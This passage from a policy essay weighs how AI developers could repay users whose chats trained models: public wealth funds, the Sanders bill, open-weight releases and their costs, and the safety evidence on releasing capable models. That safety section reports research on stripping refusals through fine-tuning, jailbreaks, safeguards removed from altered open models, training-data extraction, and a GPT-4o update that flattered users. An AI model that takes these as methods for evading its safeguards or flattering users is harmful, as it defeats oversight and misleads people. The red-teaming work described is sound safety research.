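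None of these classes is for users, but the table shows that a company can separate a voice claim from a benefit claim. Google gets money without votes, and employees get votes on a few matters without money. Anthropic's lawyers could presumably write a sixth class that let users vote on, say, how much notice the company must give before it retires a model. Investors would lose no profits, although they might object to losing control.

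Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Those people include Hanka and arguably her aunt. But they can't vote for the directors or choose the members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, since the existing trustees appoint new ones.

OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026 (TechSpot's *OpenAI is going public and overhauling ChatGPT at the same time*, 2026) but hasn't listed yet. A listing is now likely in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Because the filing is confidential, users can't learn from it whether they will be able to buy shares on special terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, knows the Reddit precedent because he was Reddit's third-largest shareholder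 when it filed to go public (OPB's *Meet RDDT*, 2024).

### Funds offered by the companies

Both companies have instead proposed sharing some of their wealth through a fund. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5% of its shares if stockholders approved. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the IPO price, so 5% would be about $55 billion.

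The fund might give money to non-profits or make "direct distributions to specific populations". Contributors could be such a population, but Anthropic's example is workers whose jobs AI disrupts, who would qualify because of harm or need rather than contribution. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company hadn't said who would oversee the fund or receive its money. Anthropic would own the fund outright, so recipients would depend on the company's continuing goodwill.

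In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. The fund would hold shares in AI companies and the wider economy, according to The Decoder. By July, OpenAI had reportedly offered the US government between 1% and 5% of its own shares to start such a fund (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*).

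OpenAI is seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make a 5% stake worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, each American would get about $9. That is more than the $2.08 each ChatGPT user would get from a 5% share of OpenAI's revenue, mainly because there are fewer Americans than ChatGPT users.

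Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that owns part of OpenAI would lose money if it regulated the company strictly. A fund could still be a good idea, but this conflict of interest is a reason to be careful about who manages the shares.

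### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, on which Verasight's poll question was based, would take much more. It would collect the public's half through a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. The tax would apply only to their AI business. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. President Trump has also talked of giving the public "pieces" of AI companies, but there was no legal mechanism for this in June (Stan, 2026, in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

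Sanders estimates that the fund would initially pay about $1,000 a year per person. Supporters put its value at nearly $7 trillion, and the bill would allow Congress to spend 5% of that a year, or about $350 billion. Paying $1,000 to 340 million people would take $340 billion, leaving about $10 billion for the schools, health care and housing the fund is also meant to support.

It is also unclear where the $350 billion would come from. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so it would have to rely on dividends, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies aren't profitable. At the IPO price, half of Anthropic would be worth about $550 billion, and 5% of that is $27.5 billion a year. Since the other shareholders would receive the same dividend, the company would have to pay out $55 billion a year. Its annualised revenue in October was about $81 billion, and it had just made an operating loss.

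The bill does more to give the public a voice. Sanders wants the public to be able to use the fund's voting shares to block harmful developments, such as decisions that cause widespread job losses. The public would act through elected government, which is close to what Himmelreich prefers to special assemblies on AI. But this voice might be weaker than it seems. If the fund held half of Anthropic's ordinary shares and the founders kept their special share, the public would have only about a quarter of the general vote. The law would have to override the founders' share to give the public control.

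### Paying everyone instead of paying contributors

MoveOn's *Tell Congress* (2026), a petition for the Sanders bill, defends a public fund on the grounds that the "labor, data, and infrastructure" of ordinary Americans power AI companies. If so many people contributed that nobody can separate their shares, paying everyone is a reasonable approximation of paying each person for their part. Like the Cali Fund, a public fund avoids having to trace anyone's data.

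It also changes who gets paid, since an American who has never typed a prompt would receive the same $1,000 as one who spent a year correcting a model's grammar. That seems unfair if the money is a reward for useful work, but not if it is the public's share of a new source of wealth. A company could also pay into a public fund and still owe something to the few users who knowingly did an annotator's work.

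The argument from data also applies to people outside the United States, but neither national fund would pay them. OpenAI writes in its paper that the solutions "must ultimately be global". Divided among eight billion people, a 5% stake in OpenAI would come to about $8 each, or 39 cents a year.

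## What releasing a model's weights would give its contributors

A company could publish the weights of a model that people's conversations had helped train, so that contributors could run it themselves. Funds and share offers, by contrast, leave the model under the company's control. The company wouldn't have to identify the contributors, because anyone could download the model. For the same reason, Hanka would get no more than someone who had never typed a prompt.

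### Degrees of release and licences

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats openness as a matter of degree. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped to build open models, writes in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) that openness depends on the licence, the cost of running the model and access to the training data, among other things.

| Degree of release | What outsiders get | Example | What the developer still controls |
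|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use of the model on the developer's servers | Claude | Price, changes and withdrawal |
| Vetted access | The same, for people the developer selects | An early preview of Meta's Muse Spark for developers | Who gets in, as well as the above |
| Open weights | A copy to run and alter | DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM | The licence terms |
| Weights, data and code | The means to study or repeat the training as well | OLMo, Pythia | The licence terms |

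Few developers release as much as the last row describes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases, and none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. If a model was trained on chats, publishing its data would mean publishing those chats, which most contributors would refuse to protect their privacy. They would do better to ask for the weights, the code and a description of the data.

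People who download the weights must also accept a licence. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by Lambert (2026), distinguishes permissive licences from custom ones, which add conditions. A permissive licence, such as the MIT licence that DeepSeek uses, lets people use, alter and sell a model if they keep the licence notice.

Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026 under a licence with most of the usual conditions, which Lambert (2026) lists in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse". A company that deploys it needs a separate agreement if its whole business makes more than $20 million a month. Everyone has to follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, and the conditions also cover altered versions and the model's answers. Hanka's group could use the model for research, but a Sorbian publisher would want legal advice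 before training a spelling checker on the model's answers.

Courts have tested few of these terms, and Lambert expects Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. Some terms would still defeat the purpose of releasing weights to contributors. For instance, Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models allowed the company to restrict use remotely, though Gemma 4 has a permissive licence.

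### What it costs to use a released model

Releasing a model's weights can satisfy a contributor's claim to access better than a user account does, because the developer can't take back a downloaded copy. But Hanka needs a computer that can run the model, or someone to run it for her.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights. It uses only 42 billion to produce each token, but all of them have to be in memory, which takes 1,632 gigabytes at two bytes per weight or 816 at one byte. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the model, so it must be compressed to roughly one byte per weight to run on them.

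Meta doesn't give the price of those computers. The prices below are assumptions, and the results are only rough.

| Way of using the model | Assumptions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Buy two desktop computers | $20,000 for both, replaced after four years, plus $300 a year for electricity | $5,300 |
| Rent a server with eight data-centre chips | $24 an hour, running all the time | About $210,000 |
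| Pay a hosting firm by the token | 10 million tokens at $2 per million | $20 |

The desktop computers would be far too expensive for Hanka alone, but 200 speakers could share them for $26.50 each a year. The speakers would often have to wait. Each machine can read 1.2 terabytes of memory a second, and each token requires reading about 42 gigabytes, so two machines working in turn could write at most 29 tokens a second for one person. The machines could serve several people at once, but hardly a whole school.

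Most people would be better off using a hosting firm. Seven platforms offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. At the assumed price, a year's use would cost Hanka about as much as one month of a typical chatbot subscription. She would depend on a company again, but she could move to another if it raised its prices or dropped the model.

That protection lasts only while enough people want the model. Someone would probably host GPT-4o for its 800,000 possible daily users. A few hundred people attached to an obscure old model might have to rent their own server. If 200 of them split the rent, each would pay over $1,000.

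Smaller models cost less to run. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion weights and runs on a single graphics chip, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. But smaller models are also weaker. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading model on a general index, and the best that runs on a single server scored 10 points below it. Rarely spoken languages may well be among the first things a small model handles badly.

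Running a model also takes skill. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% of 1,411 developers named computing costs as a challenge with open models, 24% named maintenance and 23% named deployment. Most contributors aren't developers, so they would need someone else to do this work.

### A say over one's own copy

The free software movement has argued since the 1980s that users should control their own computing. It wants them to be free to run a program for any purpose, study and change it, and share copies with or without changes. Open weights under a permissive licence give people much the same freedoms with a model, though they can't study it as thoroughly without the training data.

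Hanka's group could use those freedoms to settle the spelling question for itself, without first winning a worldwide vote. It could train its copy further on sentences that fluent speakers had checked, until the model reliably used the preferred forms. Members who disagreed could make another version.

Releasing the weights falls short of a voice claim, because the group would still have no part in the company's decisions. The company could change the hosted version, set its price and plan the next model without consulting anyone. The district office could also keep writing to Hanka's aunt with whichever version it preferred. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit, leaving an organisation, and voice, trying to change it. Open weights make exit easier. A company may listen more carefully to users who can leave, but that pressure is weak if it publishes only its older or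 less capable models.

The published version may also differ from the one that contributors knew. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it. Lambert thinks it is probably an altered Muse Spark 1.2, although version 1.3 was already out. Similar changes to GPT-4o could remove the manner that made some people want its weights.

### Who gains from a free model

Release pays nobody directly. It can also reduce the earnings that contributors might hope to share, because other companies can sell the same model.

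Suppose a company earns €50,000 a year from handling Upper Sorbian well and has agreed to pay a tenth of that to the 1,000 speakers who use the model. It then publishes the weights, and rivals take 60% of the business. The speakers' annual payment falls from €5,000 to €2,000, a loss of €3 each. If competition cuts the price of the service by €1 a month, each speaker saves €12 a year and is better off overall. A speaker who never contributed saves the same €12 without losing anything.

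Open models seem to be cheaper. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model and cost 60% as much. Anyone who pays for AI can benefit, but the heaviest users benefit most, which favours large companies over a teacher who uses it to write a few worksheets a week.

Firms with many chips can also earn money by running open models for others. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these firms, Fireworks, was handling over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. It adds that the leading developers' profit margins could collapse if open models remain good enough at a fraction of the price. Cloud and chip companies have less to fear. *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) describes Amazon and Nvidia as wanting models to become a cheap commodity,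 presumably because customers would then spend more on their servers and chips.

Some developers publish weights and still try to get part of this income. The licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require large hosting firms to make a separate agreement with the developer, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, has a revenue-sharing licence. Lambert doesn't know whether these arrangements bring in much money. The developer currently collects whatever they do bring in, but a licence of this kind could send a percentage to a fund for contributors, along the lines of the Cali Fund.

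A community can also decide it gains more by keeping control. According to Mozilla, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence designed to keep the recordings with the communities that supplied them. If Hanka's group published a model trained on its carefully checked sentences, any company could use it for free, and the group would lose most of its bargaining power.

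### Kimi, Cursor and a closed coding agent

Companies can also build closed products on open weights, as Cursor did when it built its coding agent Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the connection after users found references to Kimi and asked for an explanation. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in the statement that Willison reproduced, and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership.

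Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model, and the rest into Cursor's own training. These shares are a better measure of what each stage cost than of how much credit each company deserves, because if Moonshot hadn't published Kimi, Cursor would have had to find another base model or pay to train one.

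Neither company's statement mentions users' data, but Cursor had trained Composer 1.5 on programmers' reactions and has probably done the same with Composer 2. If it has, programmers helped improve a model that only Cursor can run. They can download Kimi, but it doesn't include those improvements.

A stricter licence might have prevented this. Copyleft, a condition used in some free software licences, requires anyone who distributes an altered version to publish it on the same terms. Ordinary copyleft wouldn't bind Cursor, which runs Composer on servers without distributing copies. Moonshot would have needed a condition that also covered hosted versions, as the Affero licence does for software. Cursor might then have chosen a different base, in which case its users would have been no better off.

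### The wider case for openness

Most people who want open models want them for reasons other than giving something back to contributors. Lambert's lecture lists four: commercial interest, scientific progress, preventing a concentration of power, and freedom. Each would apply equally to a model trained entirely on text written by paid authors.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an August 2026 essay that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI, according to Fortune (2026), and he called a balance of power the foundation of safety. His argument suits Meta, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, though that doesn't make it wrong. But companies that can afford thousands of chips would gain far more power from open weights than Hanka would, so release alone may only spread control from a few companies to a few dozen.

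Zuckerberg doesn't apply the principle to everything Meta makes, either. The company kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The security worry is that nobody can recall published weights from people who misuse them.

Lambert argues that openness is the foundation of education and scientific progress, and that the United States is losing its hold on science by keeping models closed. He and Kevin Xu also opposed a ban on open models in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026), partly because such models encourage competition. The scientific argument is strongest for models released with their data and code, because a researcher with only Kimi's weights can test what the model does but can't easily find out which conversations taught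 it to do so.

People on both sides of the debate over releasing weights can appeal to national rivalry. Zuckerberg wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones and has asked Washington for support. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead lobbied for help against large-scale distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of someone else's model, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Chinese officials discussed with leading companies whether to restrict foreign access to the country's best models, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026).

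That July report also gives users outside the United States a reason to want open weights. After a US export control order in June, Anthropic temporarily disabled its two most advanced models for all users. If Hanka had relied on one of them, she would have lost access overnight because of a decision by a government she can't vote for. An open model on a German server would have kept working. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models last summer and decided against it.

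### Who publishes weights in late 2026

OpenAI and Meta have both changed course on open weights more than once. In early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on the issue, though he said not all his colleagues agreed (quoted in Willison). That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under a permissive licence, but kept the training data and the methods behind its best models secret (Fortune, 2025). Its main launches in the autumn of 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, were hosted models.

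Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years before it released Muse Spark in April 2026. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described Muse Spark as the company's first AI model without open weights. Six months later, Meta published Muse Spark Open. These reversals show why contributors can't count on a company's general support for openness. Someone who let Meta train on her chats in 2025 because she expected another open model would have got a closed one, at least at first.

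Chinese developers have been more consistent, with Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all repeatedly releasing strong models. In October, Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western ones, excluding two new American releases, one of them Muse Spark Open. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who choose their own models, so the ranking is weak evidence of what teachers use.

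By December, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines had all announced more American open models within about a month. Anthropic continued to offer Claude only as a hosted model.

Open models are a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a public closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap varies by task, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that it was six to seven months for cybersecurity. Developers may also have better closed models that they haven't released, which would make the true gap larger.

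These releases weaken the case for demanding a particular model's weights. If Hanka only wants a capable assistant, she can already get an open model that is about three months behind the best. She has a reason to ask for the weights of the model she corrected only if it does something the open ones don't, such as using the dual correctly.

### Alternatives to release

A company could meet parts of the three claims without publishing a current model.

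| Arrangement | Access claim | Voice claim | Benefit claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access period | Secure for a fixed time | None | None |
| Delayed release | Lasting, for those who can run or host the model | Only over one's own copy | Shared with everybody |
| Weights held by a trustee | Depends on the trust's rules and money | Possible, if users help to choose the trustees | Possible, if the trust charges companies |
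| Publicly run model | Open to residents or to everyone | Through elected government | Shared with the public |

A guaranteed access period is the simplest. A company might promise to keep each model available for two years and give twelve months' notice of its retirement. This would give the GPT-4o campaigners most of what they asked for, and it needn't cost much. At the rate assumed above, one server for a model the size of Muse Spark Open would cost $210,000 a year, and subscribers who wanted the old model could pay for more servers. The promise would be worthless if the company went bankrupt, and a government order could override it.

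Under delayed release, the company would publish the weights when it retired the model. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for well over a year, while the best open models now trail the best closed ones by three to six months. A model that old would probably no longer beat the free alternatives, so the company would lose few sales by publishing it. Publication might still reveal technical secrets, and people can misuse an old model just as they can a new one.

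Software customers sometimes guard against a supplier's collapse by having a third party keep a copy of the program's code. A trustee could likewise hold a model's weights and offer access if the developer stopped doing so. The trustee would need money for servers, and it would need very good security because one leak would amount to a full release. But the trust could give users seats on its board, where they could decide how long to keep the old model running and what to charge for it, though they would have no say over the developer's new models.

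A public body could also train its own model. A Swiss consortium did so on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code, according to Mozilla. A similar project in Germany could accept the chats that Hanka's group collected. The state of Saxony, which already helps fund Sorbian institutions, could support the project on condition that the model handles Upper Sorbian well. Hanka and her aunt would have a say as voters, although Sorbian speakers are a tiny minority of Saxony's four million people.

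## Evidence on the safety of releasing capable models

Once a company has published a model's weights, it has no control over the copies people have downloaded. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what the developer can no longer do: detect misuse, strengthen safeguards as people find weaknesses, decide who gets access or withdraw the model. AISI also counts it as a benefit that no provider can change or retire an open model. Hanka wants open weights for that reason, but the same lack of control that would protect her lessons also makes release risky.

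When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI could restore the earlier version for everyone within days. If it had published the update's weights, it could only have released a better version and asked people to switch. Some would have kept the flattering one, perhaps because they liked it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that precautions matter more before an open release, because the developer can't undo it.

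### The models Anthropic withdrew in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

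If the weights had been public, the US government's order to suspend access wouldn't have affected existing copies. Whether that would have been good depends on whether the government was right. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that the concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic is not a neutral source on an order that shut down its best products, but outsiders had little other evidence.

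The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours and restore it within weeks. It also shows that hundreds of millions of people can lose access to a model over a danger nobody has publicly demonstrated.

Monitoring also reduces contributors' privacy. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks. A teacher who runs an open model on her own computer leaves no such record with a company.

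### The added danger of one more model

People can already misuse search engines, textbooks and existing AI models, so a list of everything harmful that a new model can do would overstate the danger of releasing it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed assessing marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing technology. If a library book explains how to pick a lock as well as the model does, the model's marginal risk for lock-picking is close to zero.

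Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how large the marginal risk of open models was for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They traced some of the disagreement about these risks to earlier studies examining different parts of the question under different assumptions.

Many developers now rely on marginal risk, and later work has mostly criticised how they choose the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. It also points out that the baseline may or may not include today's AI models, or the ones that competitors will probably release. If it includes future competitors, each company can behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

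Risk can also build up over successive releases if each is compared only with the models already public. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a serious attack carried out with AI, and developers consider a release acceptable if it adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk from existing public models. After ten such releases, the yearly chance could reach 2%, although every release passed the test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and contrasts it with most mature safety-critical industries, which judge the remaining risk against fixed criteria.

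*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a lower score because its framework lets the company justify a deployment by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. It also found that every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check.

Reflection AI published Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights, in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The rating means that Beam does not materially add to the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". Beam could therefore be dangerous and still earn the rating if those models were about as dangerous.

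### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers often test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but these tests give little evidence about the safety of an open model, because people can retrain it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They acted as an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain a finished model but not build one from scratch.

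Researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities held up. They then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology and another in hacking competitions.

In biology, the altered model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own tests, and beat it by one point on the other. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, with a web browser. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped, and no model could break through any of the simulated networks without hints.

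OpenAI judges such results against a threshold it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already placed o3 below it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered gpt-oss was also below the threshold, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

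This is a much better test than counting refusals, but it probably overstated the marginal risk, because Wallace and colleagues compared a version of gpt-oss deliberately retrained to be more dangerous with rival open models they hadn't retrained. In other respects they may have underestimated the danger, because they used small training sets and simple tools, and most of their tests measured harmless skills as proxies for harmful ones. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product.

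Most of the gains in biology came from the web browser and from removing refusals. Refusals had therefore provided much of the protection, and they are the safeguard an attacker can most easily remove. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against looking only at marginal risk, since a series of small increases could bring open models to the High level without any one release standing out.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

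A developer can also try to keep the model from learning dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They first removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon from the training data of some models. A program searched every document for suspicious terms, and in one version a second program checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The stricter version, without the second program, removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set.

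The filtered models did little better than chance on questions about the removed material when they had to judge each possible answer separately. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas attackers have typically undone safeguards added after the main training within a few hundred steps.

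Even harmless training can remove some of those later safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, this soon undid a safeguard designed to scramble a model's handling of dangerous topics, but it had no effect on the filtering. A Sorbian institute that taught its copy of a model a preferred spelling might remove the scrambling safeguard without noticing.

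A filtered model can still use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool, and none of the defences withstood an attack that combined access to such information with further training. Filtering also doesn't seem to prevent bad behaviour, such as abusive language or going along with harmful requests, because a model can pick that up from almost any text. The filtered models were far smaller than Beam, so the result may not hold for much more capable ones.

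Removing only part of the material may achieve little. OpenAI removed about half of some biology data from gpt-oss's training set, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on all of it.

### What open models could do in 2026

Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open models on tests of biological knowledge. The table gives three of the results. The expert scores come from other evaluations, and in the first test the experts answered only questions in their own fields.

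| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Best open model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Practical virology, text questions only | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |

All 13 models scored above the expert reference in molecular biology, but this doesn't mean that any of them could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Reflection AI stresses that the questions don't measure laboratory work or how much a model improves a person's results. The scores suggest that lack of written expertise is less of a barrier than it was, and that laboratory skill and supplies now matter more.

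Governments have run more practical tests in cybersecurity. AISI had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released in June, got about as far as a closed model released seven months earlier. On shorter tasks it was four months behind closed models. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Kimi K3, which followed in July, did better. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The test network had no human defenders or alarms, so success shows that a model can attack a small, badly protected company once it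 is inside the company's network. These tests date from July, so they may understate what open models can do now.

Safeguards did little to hinder either institute. Kimi K3 attempted attacks despite its safeguards, and AISI easily got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models, but this matters little if someone runs it privately and can remove the safeguards. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reported that almost no safeguards remained in open models that people had altered to remove them.

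*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that it is unclear how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering. Even a good test result before release therefore gives only a lower limit on what attackers might achieve, and they have years to exceed it.

### Defenders, and models that are already public

Supporters of release can reply that defenders need capable models too. A programmer who asks a model to find flaws in software may want to repair them or exploit them, and the request looks much the same in either case. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak behind the June order consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws.

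Refusals can obstruct legitimate work. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which hosted services refused to handle the real material and a self-hosted model finished the job. Open models also let a hospital examine its systems without sending confidential files to a developer, and they can be much cheaper. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long network exercises cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far. Both a small town's computer department and a criminal could afford a price that low.

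Whether releasing an AI model helps defenders or attackers more depends partly on how fast each side can use it. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and persuade everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one unfixed computer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* analyzes this question with an economic model, but six of the quantities it requires have not been measured, including how access to an AI model turns into working protection.

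AISI draws the more modest conclusion that while the best models remain closed, defenders with access to them have a few months to prepare before anyone can use similar abilities without safeguards. This is a reason to delay a model's release rather than withhold it permanently.

The other common reply is that comparable models are already public. OpenAI made this argument for gpt-oss because another open model scored about as well on most of OpenAI's biology tests. The argument is sound for a model that trails the best open ones, because an attacker would choose a better model. It is weaker for a model that would be the most capable open one, and a developer can't use it at all if competitors are waiting to cite that developer's release to justify their own.

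### Private conversations in public weights

A further risk is that models trained on people's conversations may reproduce parts of what those people typed. The developer of a hosted model can block answers that contain a certain name or phone number. If someone exercises a right to have their data erased, the developer can also retrain the model without that data and retire the old version. Once a model has been released for others to copy, the developer can still delete the person's chats from its servers and leave them out of the next model, but it can't filter or correct the copies that others hold.

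Researchers have measured memorisation mostly on text from the web. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) examined 1,800 passages produced by GPT-2 that they suspected of being memorised, and confirmed that 604 were training text. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some came from chat-room conversations. The model reproduced some passages that had appeared in only one document.

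Larger models memorise more of their training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues estimated that GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Models were more likely to complete a passage if it had appeared many times in training, or if the researchers gave them more of its beginning.

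Hosted models have leaked training data too. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages. OpenAI could watch for such queries and block them, but someone with a model's weights can try as many prompts as they like without being noticed.

These experiments used older models and don't show how often a model repeats its users' chats. How a company uses a chat probably matters a great deal. If it trains the model to imitate Hanka's corrected sentence, her words could end up in the weights, whereas a thumbs-down conveys much less of what she wrote. Most chats appear only once, which should reduce the risk. But Hanka might paste in her class list every week to make a seating plan, and the same 24 names would then appear in the training data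 dozens of times.

Developers try to prevent this. Reflection AI removed duplicate and near-duplicate text before training Beam, partly to reduce memorisation, and scrubbed sensitive personal information from the data. Such filters work best on information in a regular format, like phone numbers. A remark that the new boy stammers when his father visits contains no name or number, but many people in his village could identify him from it.

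Small percentages can still affect many people. If a company trained a model on 100 million conversations and others could recover part of one in every 100,000, that would expose parts of 1,000 conversations, and the company might never learn whose they were.

The public availability of comparable models doesn't reduce this risk. Another model may be as capable in virology, but it was not trained on the chat about the boy, so all of the risk to him comes from releasing this one. That risk also doesn't shrink as better models appear, unlike the risk that someone will use an old model for a cyberattack.

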